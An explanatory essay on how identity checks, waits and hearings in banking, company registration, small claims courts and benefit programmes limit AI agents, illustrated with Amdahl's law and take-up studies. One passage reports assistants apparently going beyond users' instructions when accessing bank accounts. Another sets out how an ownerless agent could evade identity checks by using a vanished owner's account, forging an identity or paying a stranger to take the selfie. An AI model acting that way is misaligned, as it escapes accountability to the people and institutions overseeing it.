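# Institutional friction as a brake on what AI agents can do in the world

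## What institutional friction is and why it might limit AI agents

Institutional friction is the time, effort and proof that an organisation requires before it acts on a request. Banks ask for documents and then take days to check them. Courts accept filings only in a set form, company registries require details of who owns and runs a business, and some public offices require applicants to appear in person. People designed these requirements for other people, but AI agents now face them too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that runs on a large language model, has access to tools and acts with some autonomy, which includes an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. An agent may be able to plan a business in a minute, but somebody still has to register the business and open its bank account, and the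 registry and the bank determine how long those steps take.

### A company and its bank account

Meow, an American financial technology company, sells business accounts that AI agents can operate; two partner banks provide the banking. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026), written for Meow, lists what an applicant needs to open an account for a limited liability company (LLC): a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with the LLC's tax number, the state document that created the LLC, an operating agreement that shows who may sign, photo identification for each signatory, a business email address, and details of everyone who owns 25% or more. Most of the manual work is a person retyping information from these documents into form fields, such as the tax number from the IRS letter and the ownership shares from the operating agreement.

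An agent can take over the retyping. It signs up with the email address, opens the inbox its user has given it access to, finds the passcode and confirms the account. It extracts the company's details from the documents and submits them. Then it sends the owner a link and has to wait. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, and Plaid, an outside company, verifies the owner's identity. Arvanaghi says this takes roughly five minutes and is the one step that needs a human, "by design, not by limitation". Once Plaid confirms the identity, Meow issues the agent a key that lets it read the account and prepare payments for the owner to approve.

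This is a vendor describing its own product, and Meow's pages are not quite consistent. The launch post, Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026), says that an agent can form the company and open the account in a single conversation. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes agent-driven incorporation as a planned feature and leaves the filing to specialist formation services, with a wait of one to two weeks for the tax number. It is therefore unclear how much of the formation the agent does. Human involvement is much more certain, because American rules require it at two points.

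To get a tax number, an applicant must first name someone who controls the entity and its assets. Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, that party "must be a person, not an entity", except for government bodies. When the company then opens a bank account, the bank must identify and verify the natural persons who own or control it, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat these checks for every new account, but they must still do so when a company first opens an account and when facts cast doubt on the ownership information, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

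The process in Britain is similar. According to the government's guidance, *Register your company*, registration costs £100 and usually takes less than 24 hours, and a company with several directors must supply a personal code for each of them. Directors get the code from the registrar, Companies House, after proving their identity with an app, by answering security questions, at a Post Office, or through an authorised professional such as an accountant. The app takes under two and a half minutes on average, according to Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025). The company then needs a bank account. Better Business Finance's *Opening a bank account* gives 10 working days as the usual time for the bank's checks once it has all the documents, and longer where directors or investors are abroad. An agent that completes the application in seconds still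 has to wait those two weeks. Small choices can also require a paper application. A founder who wants to leave "limited" out of the company's name must register by post, with a cheque for £124, and wait 8 to 10 days.

### Principals, delegation and interfaces

The owner holding the phone is the agent's principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for what it does. Delegation is the principal's grant of authority to the agent. The owner can delegate easily with an instruction and a password, but the bank has a harder task because it must work out what sent a request and on whose behalf. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs.

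Few existing systems offer that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that developers adapted most of the authorisation protocols agents use from ones designed for web applications and human users. It identifies one exception, the Agent Payments Protocol. Under this protocol, the user signs a mandate and the agent presents it to the payment service, which can check cryptographically that a human authorised the purchase.

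A machine-usable interface, such as an API (application programming interface), is a documented way for software to read from or submit to an institution. Companies House, for example, publishes technical specifications so that developers can write programs that file company information directly. Such an interface means an agent does not have to navigate a website designed for people, but it does not establish who is filing. The director's code must still come from a director who has passed the identity check. That check is a form of identity proofing, which means establishing that an applicant is a particular real person, rather than logging in someone the institution already knows.

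### What friction costs people, and which part of it software can take over

Scholars of public administration studied friction long before AI agents existed. Their central concept is administrative burden, meaning how hard it is for a person to deal with government. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys in which 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax benefit for low earners, did not know about it. Compliance costs are the work of following the rules, such as completing forms, supplying documents and attending interviews. When researchers asked likely eligible people why they were not receiving food stamps, 40% emphasised the paperwork.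 Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy. Some eligible people did not want to be seen using food stamps in a shop.

Schmitz and colleagues match each of these costs with things that agents can do. An agent can explain the rules in plain language and watch for entitlements that its user has missed. It can draft the text, work through the website, collect the attachments and keep track of deadlines. It can also chase a late decision or deal with a rejection, which spares the user repeated phone calls. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* describes how a British government team uses the three costs as prompts when considering what an agent for citizens should do. Much of this is still hypothetical. In the surges of AI-assisted requests that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a language model had nearly always written the text while a person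 completed the remaining steps by hand.

The three-way division sorts burdens by what they demand of a person, so it misses a distinction that matters when the applicant is software. Its compliance category includes both labour and proof. Copying a tax number into a form is labour that anyone or anything competent can do, whereas showing one's own face to a camera is proof that only one person in the world can supply. Better models make the labour easier, but they don't give an agent an honest way to acquire a face or a Social Security number.

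"Sludge" and "red tape" imply a judgement that "burden" does not. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, uses "sludge" for frictions that are excessive or unjustified. In the academic literature, "red tape" excludes rules that serve a legitimate purpose, and research on it has traditionally focused on employees more than citizens. Moynihan and colleagues hold that burdens often serve legitimate purposes and are not bad in themselves. Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan (2020), in *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!*, compare these three ideas with a fourth from economics, the ordeal, which is a requirement that takes effort and benefits no one, and so screens out applicants who value the outcome less. "Institutional friction" is as neutral as "burden", so calling the selfie friction leaves open whether the bank is right to ask for it. The term is also broader, since it covers banks and other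 private bodies and includes waiting as well as work.

### Who stands behind the agent

How much a given check obstructs an agent depends mostly on whether the agent has a principal, and of what kind.

The identity check is trivial for an agent acting for a person who lends it their identity, such as a founder who asks it to set up her company. The British check takes her two and a half minutes, in a procedure that lasts up to a day at the registry and perhaps two weeks at the bank. She normally does it only once, and because the code belongs to her, she can use it again for other companies. Companies House even expects people to share the code with those they trust to file for them. The agent may have more trouble with an institution that does not recognise the delegation, since a bank can object to access that its customer has allowed. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing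 U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (2026) reported in October that lenders were pushing back against such access. Some assistants appeared to have gone beyond their users' instructions, which raised the question of who is responsible when something goes wrong.

An agent acting for an organisation relies on the organisation's existing standing. The company already has a tax number and an account, and its owners went through an identity check when they opened that account. The agent is added as another user. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International through which agents can move money under set permissions. Meow gives each agent its own key to the company's account, and the owner can revoke the key at any time. Technical standards are moving in the same direction. According to *AI Identity*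 (2026), the standards community has mostly chosen to treat agents as "workloads", meaning programs with their own credentials, rather than as users. One industry group wants an owner on record for every such credential. Much of the remaining friction is internal and concerns which payments the agent may make alone and which need a signature. External friction can return if every agent gets its own LLC, as Meow's launch post suggests, because each LLC is a new customer and the bank must identify its owner again.

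An agent with no principal has no human to turn to for help. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a plausible way for an agent to end up in this position. A program gathers articles, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter, collects the money and pays its own bills. Then the record of who owns it disappears, and the program keeps running. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that agents could create other agents without any human telling them to, and that nobody would own the new agents. Such a system has no birth certificate, passport or social security number. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that it cannot use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor it. Even a shell company or a trust leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries.

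The five-minute selfie check stops this agent because it requires a legal identity, which the founder has and the ownerless program lacks. More skill or effort would not help, since the obstacle is legal rather than technical. Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that banks could let accounts transact with anyone who knows the passcode, and that accounts do not need a person's name on them to function. Legislators and regulators impose that requirement and could remove it.

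A program could still get around the check, which limits how much we can rely on it. An orphaned program could keep using an account that its vanished owner opened, until the bank had reason to doubt its ownership records. It could forge an identity, since Companies House describes impersonation as much more difficult under the new checks, "but not impossible". Or it could pay a stranger to take the selfie. The IRS forbids a version of this by barring nominees with little or no control over a company's assets from applying for its tax number, but that ban is harder to enforce than a request for a photograph.

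Claims that an agent has already managed without human involvement deserve some suspicion for the same reason. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports a developer's claim that an agent called Manfred "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation. Manfred's posts mention an employer identification number, but the IRS requires applications for that number to include the name and taxpayer number of a human who controls the entity. Either someone let Manfred use their identity, in which case it has a human principal, or the application broke the rules.

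### How strong the brake is, and how long it will last

This raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much institutional friction reduces what agents can get done for each kind of principal. The company example gives a mixed answer, since an agent removes hours of typing but doesn't shorten the bank's ten working days. The second is how long that friction will last, since institutions can tighten or loosen their requirements. Britain made identity verification compulsory for company directors on 18 November 2025, and less than three months later FinCEN stopped requiring American banks to repeat their identity checks at every new account.

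On one view, institutions will slow AI's effects on the world for decades, because banks, courts and agencies change their rules through legislation, litigation and long negotiation, which better models do not speed up. Any step that requires a recognised person, an official's judgement or a fixed wait would therefore limit what agents can accomplish, however fast the other steps become.

The opposing view is that agents will meet the requirements by having a willing human supply the face or signature, or avoid them by using routes such as cryptocurrency that require neither. In *Levels of Friction*, thezvi takes a position close to this view, arguing that AI already makes easy many tasks that were legal but annoying, and that more capable systems may also lower barriers that now look far more solid.

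## How to find the step in a procedure that limits an agent

Procedures consist of different steps, so neither view can be right about all of them. A founder registering a second British company can reuse the code she already has, while a plaintiff in a Californian small claims court has to attend a hearing for each claim. The step that limits an agent is the one that sets the procedure's total time or the number of cases that can pass through it. Listing the steps and putting two numbers beside each one is enough to find it. Often one step sets the time and another sets the number of cases.

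### The method

1. List every step from finding out the rules to receiving the decision, including what the institution and third parties do.
2. Label each step as information (finding out the rules and facts), writing, submission (getting the papers and the fee to the institution), identity (proving who the applicant is, or giving a signature that binds them), presence (a person at a place or on a call), waiting, or human decision (an official's judgement).
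3. Record the human hours and the elapsed days for each step. Use official processing times where they exist, and mark every guess as a guess.
4. Decide which steps an agent shortens, and by how much. The candidates are usually information, writing and submission, although only testing can establish whether an agent really completes them.
5. Add up both columns again. The step with the most days left limits speed. The step with the most human hours left limits volume, unless the institution caps applications or cannot keep up with them.

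A step with two labels should become two steps. "Complete and sign the form" contains a writing step, which an agent can do, and an identity step, which it can't. Keeping them together would wrongly treat either all of the work as automatable or none of it.

It also helps to note whether a human step recurs. A founder verifies her identity with Companies House only once, so the time this takes per company falls as she registers more of them. A court hearing, however, takes as long for the hundredth claim as for the first.

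### Why a fast agent may save little time

Amdahl's law gives the effect on total time. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, to show how much a whole computer gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes.

An illustrative procedure lasts 15 days. Preparing the application takes 3 days (24 hours of work), an appointment takes 1 day (2 hours of work), and the other 11 days are waiting. Preparation is a fifth of the total, so p is 0.2. If an agent prepares the application 20 times faster, s is 20 and the whole procedure speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.01), or 1.23. Preparation then takes 0.15 days instead of 3, and the procedure takes 12.15 days instead of 15.

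Speeding up preparation more than twentyfold would save less than four more hours, because the procedure would still last 12 days if preparation took no time at all. The office could save the applicant as much time as an agent that prepared everything instantly by cutting its own waiting time from 11 days to 8.

### Why friction can limit speed without limiting volume

The result is very different when measured in hours of human work. The procedure used to take 26 hours. If the agent does all the preparation, only the 2-hour appointment remains, and one person can file 13 times as many cases in the same working time. Each case still takes more than 12 days, mostly because of the 11-day wait, but waiting requires no work and a person can have any number of applications waiting at once, so the appointment is what limits how many cases they can file.

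Suppose the office replaces the appointment with a five-minute remote check. Twenty-six hours is 1,560 minutes, so one person can file 312 times as many cases as before, though total time falls by one more day at most. The change looks minor to someone with one application, but it removes nearly all of the limit on someone with hundreds.

The factor of 312 holds only if nobody reads what the agent wrote. If the applicant spends an hour checking each case, it drops to 24. With the appointment still in place, it drops from 13 to about 9. Once the remote check replaces the appointment, the main limit on volume is how carefully the applicant checks each case, which the institution can't control.

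For example, NIH (2025), the American government's main funder of medical research, said it had evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The tools did not have to shorten the round, because they reduced the work per application and the deadline was the same for one application as for forty.

### A small claim in California

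Small claims courts settle disputes over modest sums without lawyers, for example when a landlord keeps a deposit. Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Small Claims Packet* (2026) sets out the procedure in a 12-item checklist, which makes the table easy to fill in. The packet does not give hours of work, so the hours below are assumptions, as are the days before filing.

| Step | Label | Plaintiff's hours (assumed) | Elapsed days | Who does it once there is an agent |
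|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the deadline, the right courthouse and the defendant's exact legal name | Information | 3 | 2 (assumed) | Agent |
| Ask the defendant to pay | Writing | 1 | 2 (assumed) | Agent |
| Fill in the claim form | Writing | 2 | 1 (assumed) | Agent |
| Read the form and sign it under penalty of perjury | Identity | 0.5 | Same day | Plaintiff |
| File online and pay $30 to $75 | Submission | 0.5 | Same day | Agent |
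| Wait for the hearing | Waiting | 0 | 20 to 70 (official); 45 used here | Nobody |
| Have another adult hand the papers to the defendant | Presence | 1 | Inside the wait | Process server, whom the agent books |
| Assemble the evidence | Information and writing | 4 | Inside the wait | Agent |
| Attend the hearing | Presence | 3 | Same day | Plaintiff |
| Judge decides | Human decision | 0 | Varies; the decision usually comes by post | Judge |
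| **Total** | | **15** | **50, plus any wait for the decision** | |

The waiting time comes from Public.Law's *CA Civ Proc Code Section 116.330*, under which the clerk sets the hearing between 20 and 70 days after ordering the parties to appear. The table uses the midpoint.

An agent that works 20 times faster cuts the five days before filing to a quarter of a day. The total falls from 50 days to 45.25, a speed-up of 1.10. The speed-up would be 1.23 with the earliest possible hearing date and 1.07 with the latest. If the defendant takes two weeks to answer the demand for payment, those two weeks count as waiting and the speed-up shrinks further.

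The plaintiff's time per claim falls from 15 hours to the 3.5 she needs to check and sign the form and attend the hearing, so she could bring about four times as many claims. She could bring even more with remote hearings. According to *How to Sue in Small Claims Court*, by the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs, anyone in a small claims case there can appear by video or telephone for free. If that cuts the hearing to an hour by removing the travel and waiting, her total falls to 1.5 hours, and she could bring ten times as many claims as she could at 15 hours each.

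These assumptions favor the agent by supposing that every receipt is somewhere the agent can search, and that a plaintiff needs only half an hour to check a statement she signs under penalty of perjury. They also work against the agent by including a hearing, which many plaintiffs never reach. The Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) counts 30,160 small claims that ended before trial in 2024–25, for instance by dismissal, and 36,997 that ended after one, with figures missing for a few courts. A plaintiff whose opponent pays once the papers arrive skips the hearing, the most time-consuming step left in the table.

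### The same table for each kind of principal

For a person suing on her own account, the table applies unchanged. She must be at least 18, sign the claim and attend the hearing herself. She cannot send a lawyer or an agent in her place, because the statute in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) normally allows no individual other than the plaintiff and the defendant to take part. An agent can do her clerical work very well, but the hearing limits how many claims she can bring.

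A company can spread the work over its staff, but it has to appear through an employee, officer or director, and it may not employ that person solely to represent it in small claims court. This rule predates AI agents, but it prevents a company from scaling up in the obvious way, by having an agent write claims all day while one employee sits in hearings. If an office manager instead spent one day a week on claims and attended hearings by video, she could handle about 32 claims a year by hand and about 277 with an agent, on the assumptions above. A company may also claim only up to $6,250, compared with $12,500 for a person.

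An agent without a principal cannot bring any claims. It has no age to state and no signature that would expose anyone to a perjury charge, and nobody can attend the hearing on its behalf. Amdahl's law is no use here, because an applicant that can never complete one step will never finish, however fast the other steps are. Selling the debt to a human would not help either. Contra Costa County Superior Court explains that, apart from two technical exceptions, only the original owner of a claim may sue in this court, so a buyer would have to go to a different one.

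The ranking changes when a human has to complete the step only once. In British company registration, a founder or an established firm has little left to do after registering a first company, while an agent with no owner cannot register any.

### When a cap or a queue becomes the limit

The number of cases an applicant can complete in a year is the smallest of three numbers: how many they have time for, how many the rules allow them, and how many the institution can process. Agents raise only the first, so as agents become more capable, one of the other two is more often the limit.

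In California, nobody may file more than two small claims over $2,500 in a calendar year anywhere in the state. By hand, two claims take the plaintiff 30 hours. With an agent and video hearings they take 3, which saves her 27 hours but doesn't let her file a third claim over $2,500 that year.

There is no cap on claims below $2,500, and the filing fee matters more. After 12 claims in a year, each further claim costs $100 to file, and the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs warns that a plaintiff who wins gets back only the ordinary fee. For a claim of up to $1,500 the ordinary fee is $30, so a frequent filer loses $70 even when she wins. That loss hardly matters on a $1,400 claim, but it makes a $60 claim pointless no matter how much of the work the agent does.

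Institutions can impose a cap quickly when volume jumps. After receiving 40 applications from some researchers, NIH limited each researcher to six a year and announced the limit less than two months before it took effect. Relaxing a cap can take longer. In 2026 a California bill, AB 1827, proposed to raise the dollar limits and allow three larger claims a year instead of two. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1827 (Chen)* (2026) includes a statement from the bill's author that still mentions up to 10 filings a year, so the proposal had already been scaled back. The bill passed the lower house with no votes against, but it was still before the Senate at the end of June.

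The courts' policymaking body, the Judicial Council, opposed the bill, arguing that judges already had packed calendars and that extra claims would lengthen the wait for everyone. The council didn't estimate how many extra claims there would be, and it was objecting to higher dollar limits, not to AI. But extra claims would have the same effect on the calendar whatever caused them. The courts that reported figures held about 37,000 small claims trials in 2024–25, or roughly 710 a week. If those courts were already hearing as many cases as they could, and agents raised the number of claims that go to trial by a tenth, about 3,700 cases would be waiting after a year, which is more than five weeks of hearings.

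A plaintiff with an agent would save less than five days on preparation but wait about 36 days longer in the queue, while a plaintiff without one would only have the longer wait. So although each user gains from an agent while few others have one, widespread use can make everyone's case take longer than before. The number of judges is then the limiting step for speed as well as for volume.

### How the method can mislead

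Adding up the days for each step gives the total time only when the steps happen one after another. In California, the plaintiff must have another adult serve the defendant, or formally hand over the papers, at least 15 days before the hearing if the defendant lives in the county. Those 15 days fall within the 20 to 70 days of waiting, so adding them again would count them twice. The total time depends only on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, so an agent that books a process server in a minute instead of a day normally does not make the hearing any earlier.

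A parallel step can still become the limiting one if it goes wrong. For $15 the court will serve the papers by certified mail, but this often fails because the defendant doesn't sign for the letter. Contra Costa County Superior Court tells plaintiffs to check the result after two weeks. If the hearing is 30 days away, a plaintiff who then learns that the letter failed has one day left to get the papers delivered by hand. If she misses it, the court postpones the trial. An agent that checks the case record every morning could prevent that delay, which may be worth more than all the typing it does, although the table doesn't include this benefit.

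Officials also have discretion, so actual processing times can differ from official ones. A California clerk, for example, may mail the claim to the defendant and wait for proof that it arrived before setting a hearing date. Los Angeles County notes that the court may extend the period of 20 to 70 days. The Judicial Council of California lists a target of closing 90% of small claims within 70 days and all of them within 90. Where an institution publishes the times it actually achieved, the table should use those instead of official estimates or targets. Officials can also react to how an application was prepared, which matters for agents. NIH, for example, no longer treats an application that AI substantially developed as the applicant's own original idea. If it detects the AI's part after making an award, it may withhold future awards or end the grant.

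The table also describes only one place, and the result can be quite different elsewhere. In England and Wales, the median small claim took 37.6 weeks to get from issue to trial in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*. If preparation also takes five days there, an agent would speed up a claim by less than 2%. The courts had cut the median by more than five weeks in a year, over seven times what an agent could save.

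A plaintiff can rarely take advantage of such differences. She must usually sue where the defendant lives or where the dispute arose, and a California court will dismiss a claim filed in the wrong place unless every defendant turns up and agrees to go ahead. Someone forming a company has much more choice. A founder in any country can have an accountant or solicitor registered with Companies House verify her identity. An agent that compares registries could therefore avoid a slow one, and a table for that registry would overstate how much friction holds the agent back.

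Even a single jurisdiction may offer another route. A Californian company with hundreds of unpaid invoices over $2,500 can use the next tier of the civil courts, which handles "limited civil cases". Only 3% of the limited civil cases closed in 2024–25 had gone to trial, compared with 55% of small claims, so the company would seldom face the hearing that dominates the small claims table. However, this route often requires a lawyer, costs more to file and takes longer. The Judicial Council aims to close 90% of limited civil cases within 12 months. The route is a poor choice for one invoice, but a company with an agent and 500 invoices might accept the longer wait to escape the cap of two small claims over $2,500.

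## How much friction deters people, and what that implies for software

A tenant whose old landlord owes her $300 can take him to small claims court, but if the claim takes the 15 hours assumed above, she may well give up the money. The table of steps leaves out people like her because it starts with someone who has already decided to claim. Researchers have measured how many people give up, mostly in American benefit programmes. Their results are good evidence of the amount of demand that friction holds back, but much weaker evidence of whether it will hold back agents.

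### When an application is worth the trouble

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that tiresome applications, which they named "ordeals", can help direct benefits to the people who gain most from them. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If the effort of applying lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first person will apply. The government then gives its money to the person who values it more without having to identify them. The effort is wasted, but they argued that better targeting can be worth the waste.

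In their example, everyone who applies gets the benefit. Real applications can fail, so a sensible applicant multiplies the benefit by the chance of getting it:

apply if p × B > c, or equivalently if p > c / B

Here p is the chance of success, B is the benefit and c is the cost of applying, including the value of the applicant's time. If the benefit is $300 and the cost is $200, only people with at least a 67% chance of success apply. If an agent cuts the cost to $5, the threshold falls to about 1.7%.

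Suppose an institution has 1,000 potential applicants whose chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100%. When the hassle of applying costs $200, about 333 of them apply and 278 succeed. At $5, about 983 apply and 500 succeed. The number of people who get the benefit rises by 80%, but the institution has three times as many applications to read and nearly nine times as many to reject. Only about a third of the 650 extra applicants succeed.

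Few people do this arithmetic before they fill in a form, and stigma or confusion can put them off a benefit that is clearly worth having. Schmitz and colleagues accept this but argue that the model often describes a population well even when it describes individuals badly. The field studies suggest that the model predicts the direction of the effects correctly but underestimates their size, because small hassles deter far more people than the time involved would justify.

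### What happened when applying became easier or harder

Claiming a missed tax credit is close to the $5 case. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS to write to 35,050 Californian tax filers who seemed eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit but had neither claimed it on their return nor answered a first reminder. Only 22% claimed it, though they just had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope. The average credit was $511, and a typical recipient had an income of about $14,000, or roughly $7 an hour for full-time work. Even if the worksheet took an hour, a 1.4% chance of success would have justified the time.

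The researchers randomly varied the mailing. Simplifying it raised claims from 14% to 23%, and stating the possible benefit in the headline raised them to 31%. Telling people the worksheet took less than 10 minutes made no difference, and neither did messages intended to reduce stigma or the fear of a penalty. In accompanying surveys, people already thought the form was quick but underestimated both their chance of being eligible and the size of the credit. The recipients had passed up two earlier opportunities, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people who miss out.

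Applying for food benefits takes more work. In a survey from the late 1990s, the average application for food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), took about five hours, including two trips. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) tested the effect of help with applying on about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania. All received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and so probably qualified for SNAP, but none had enrolled. A third got nothing, a third got a letter saying they were likely eligible, and a third got the letter with a phone number for Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit organisation. Its staff filled in and submitted the form for callers, helped them collect documents and dealt with queries from the state. After nine months, 6% of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11%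 of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help.

This is the closest these studies come to giving people an agent. The organisation took over most of the writing and submission, and callers who went on to apply spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone. However, only about 30% of the people who received either letter called, which limited what any amount of help could achieve. Under the simple model, applications should be weaker on average when applying is easier, yet about 75% succeeded in all three groups. But the letters went only to people who probably qualified, and an agent that applies for anything its user might conceivably get would be less selective.

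Help with a form can also affect much larger decisions, such as whether to go to college. In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) used the tax preparation firm H&R Block to help people apply for federal student aid. For students who were financially dependent on their parents, the programme cost about $88 per participant and $1,100 for each additional student who went to college. That works out at about eight extra students for every 100 participants, compared with fewer than two among independent students. A US Department of Education review of the study, covering 8,506 students, found that the randomised trial met its standards "with reservations". The researchers expected a more automated version to cost less per person, and an AI agent would be roughly that kind of version.

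Other studies measured what happens when friction increases. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, looked at the closing of local Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether they qualify medically. They compared the areas around closed offices with areas whose nearest office closed several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%, and the effects lasted at least two years.

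The extra inconvenience seems slight by comparison. The drive to the nearest open office grew by about 10 minutes, the wait for walk-in visitors by about 5 minutes and the processing time by 3.4 days. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, only 4% to driving distance and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. People on the verge of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, which seems implausible since the closings mostly discouraged people with low earnings. More likely, many of them needed help and stopped trying when it became harder to get.

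From June 2018, Arkansas required Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to spend 80 hours a month on work or a similar activity, unless they were exempt. The friction was a monthly online report. People could lose their insurance after three months in a year in which they did not meet the requirement or did not submit the report. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) analysed telephone surveys of 5,955 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states, taken before and after the change. The share of the target group with Medicaid or subsidised private insurance fell by 13.2 percentage points compared with other ages and states, and employment did not rise.

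Nearly 97% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so the reporting probably caused many people to lose insurance that the rules entitled them to keep. Only 49% of those whom the state had told to report did so regularly. Twenty-two people said they didn't report because they weren't meeting the requirement, but according to their other answers, all 22 were. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 23.3 points and only 14% of the people contacted completed the survey. The direction is much clearer, since 18,000 adults had lost coverage by April 2019, when a federal judge halted the policy, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020).

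Having to make even one extra choice can deter people. Massachusetts used to assign a health plan to people on the lowest incomes who qualified for free insurance but did not pick a plan. Shepard and Wagner (2025) found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* that enrolment fell by 33% when the state stopped doing this. In an earlier version of the research, *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (2023), they calculated that the extra step deterred as many people as a $470 increase in premiums would have.

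### Who gives up

Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped that ordeals would deter the people who need a benefit least. The Pennsylvania trial partly supports them. The people who enrolled because of a letter or the offer of help qualified for smaller benefits and were less ill than the average person who enrolled without either, so friction had been keeping out relatively well-off people. Deshpande and Li cite a similar result from Indonesia, where making households apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, disproportionately screened out higher-income households.

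Other studies found the opposite. Complicated tax-credit mailings put off the poorest recipients most. The extra step in Massachusetts excluded people who were younger, healthier and poorer. When Social Security offices closed, applications fell by about 10% and awards by about 16%, so the acceptance rate dropped by about 7%. If the closings had mainly discouraged weak claims, the acceptance rate would have risen.

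Differences in the kind of cost explain some of the disagreement. Suppose an application for a $300 benefit takes five hours. That time is worth $200 to someone who values an hour at $40 and $50 to someone who values it at $10, so the better-paid person needs a 67% chance of success to apply and the other needs only 17%. Nichols and Zeckhauser had this sort of screening in mind. But if the form is so confusing that the lower-paid person needs 20 hours, the cost is $200 for both and the form no longer screens between them. If it takes her any longer, it deters her more than the better-paid person, which is the opposite of what it should do. Deshpande and Li make the same point formally in an appendix, where the standard model's result reverses once the cost of applying is mental effort instead of time.

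Some people also face requirements that they can't meet at all. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) studies SNAP's work rules for adults without dependants, who must work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their benefits for more than three months in three years. A federal law suspended the rules nationwide from April 2009, and statewide waivers mostly kept them off until 2015. They then returned in some counties before others. The paper uses administrative records from five states to compare people aged 45 to 49, who had to comply, with people aged 50 to 55, who did not, in counties with and without the rules. Bringing the rules back reduced SNAP participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%. It did not increase employment or earnings, and it disproportionately removed people with lower incomes.

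Cai and colleagues argue that a person who cannot find 80 hours of work, or cannot document it, loses the whole benefit, less the trouble of claiming it. They say the standard model misses this loss because it assumes that anyone deterred by slightly more hassle was almost indifferent to claiming, and so loses very little by dropping out. Counting such losses raises the estimated loss to participants, per dollar the government saves, from $1.27 to $2.19.

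Take-up is not always a good measure of success, either. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) compares two policies for WIC, an American food programme for mothers and young children. The policy that raises participation more does less good per dollar, because the other attracts people who value the programme more. Whether a friction screens out the right people also depends on whom the programme is for. Under the government's own definition of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that closing offices cost society 5.4 times what it saved, but if only people with the most severe conditions deserve the benefit, the closings did more good than harm.

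The evidence does not support a general claim that ordeals direct help to the neediest people. Requirements that take up time sometimes screen out people who are better off, while confusing rules and demands for documents tend to exclude people who are worse off. Offering help does not fully correct this if people have to ask for it. In Pennsylvania, the 70% who never called looked needier than the people who did. Webb hopes that agents might reduce inequality of access by handling these requirements for people, but an assistant that waits for instructions could, like the phone line, do the most for people who already know there is something to ask about.

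### What these results predict about agents

Even if one extra step stops a third of people, several steps may not stop most AI agents. The people in these studies left letters unread, misjudged whether they qualified, lost track of monthly reports and gave up on busy offices. Software can read every letter on the day it arrives and submit a report each month without feeling embarrassed or bored. Agents can fail in other ways, such as misreading a form or getting stuck on a website, but studies of people can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

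The studies do show how much demand the friction holds back. When human helpers took over the work, or somebody made it simpler, many more people applied. An agent that took over the same work should have a similar effect, so the more people a hassle deters today, the more applications should rise once agents are in common use.

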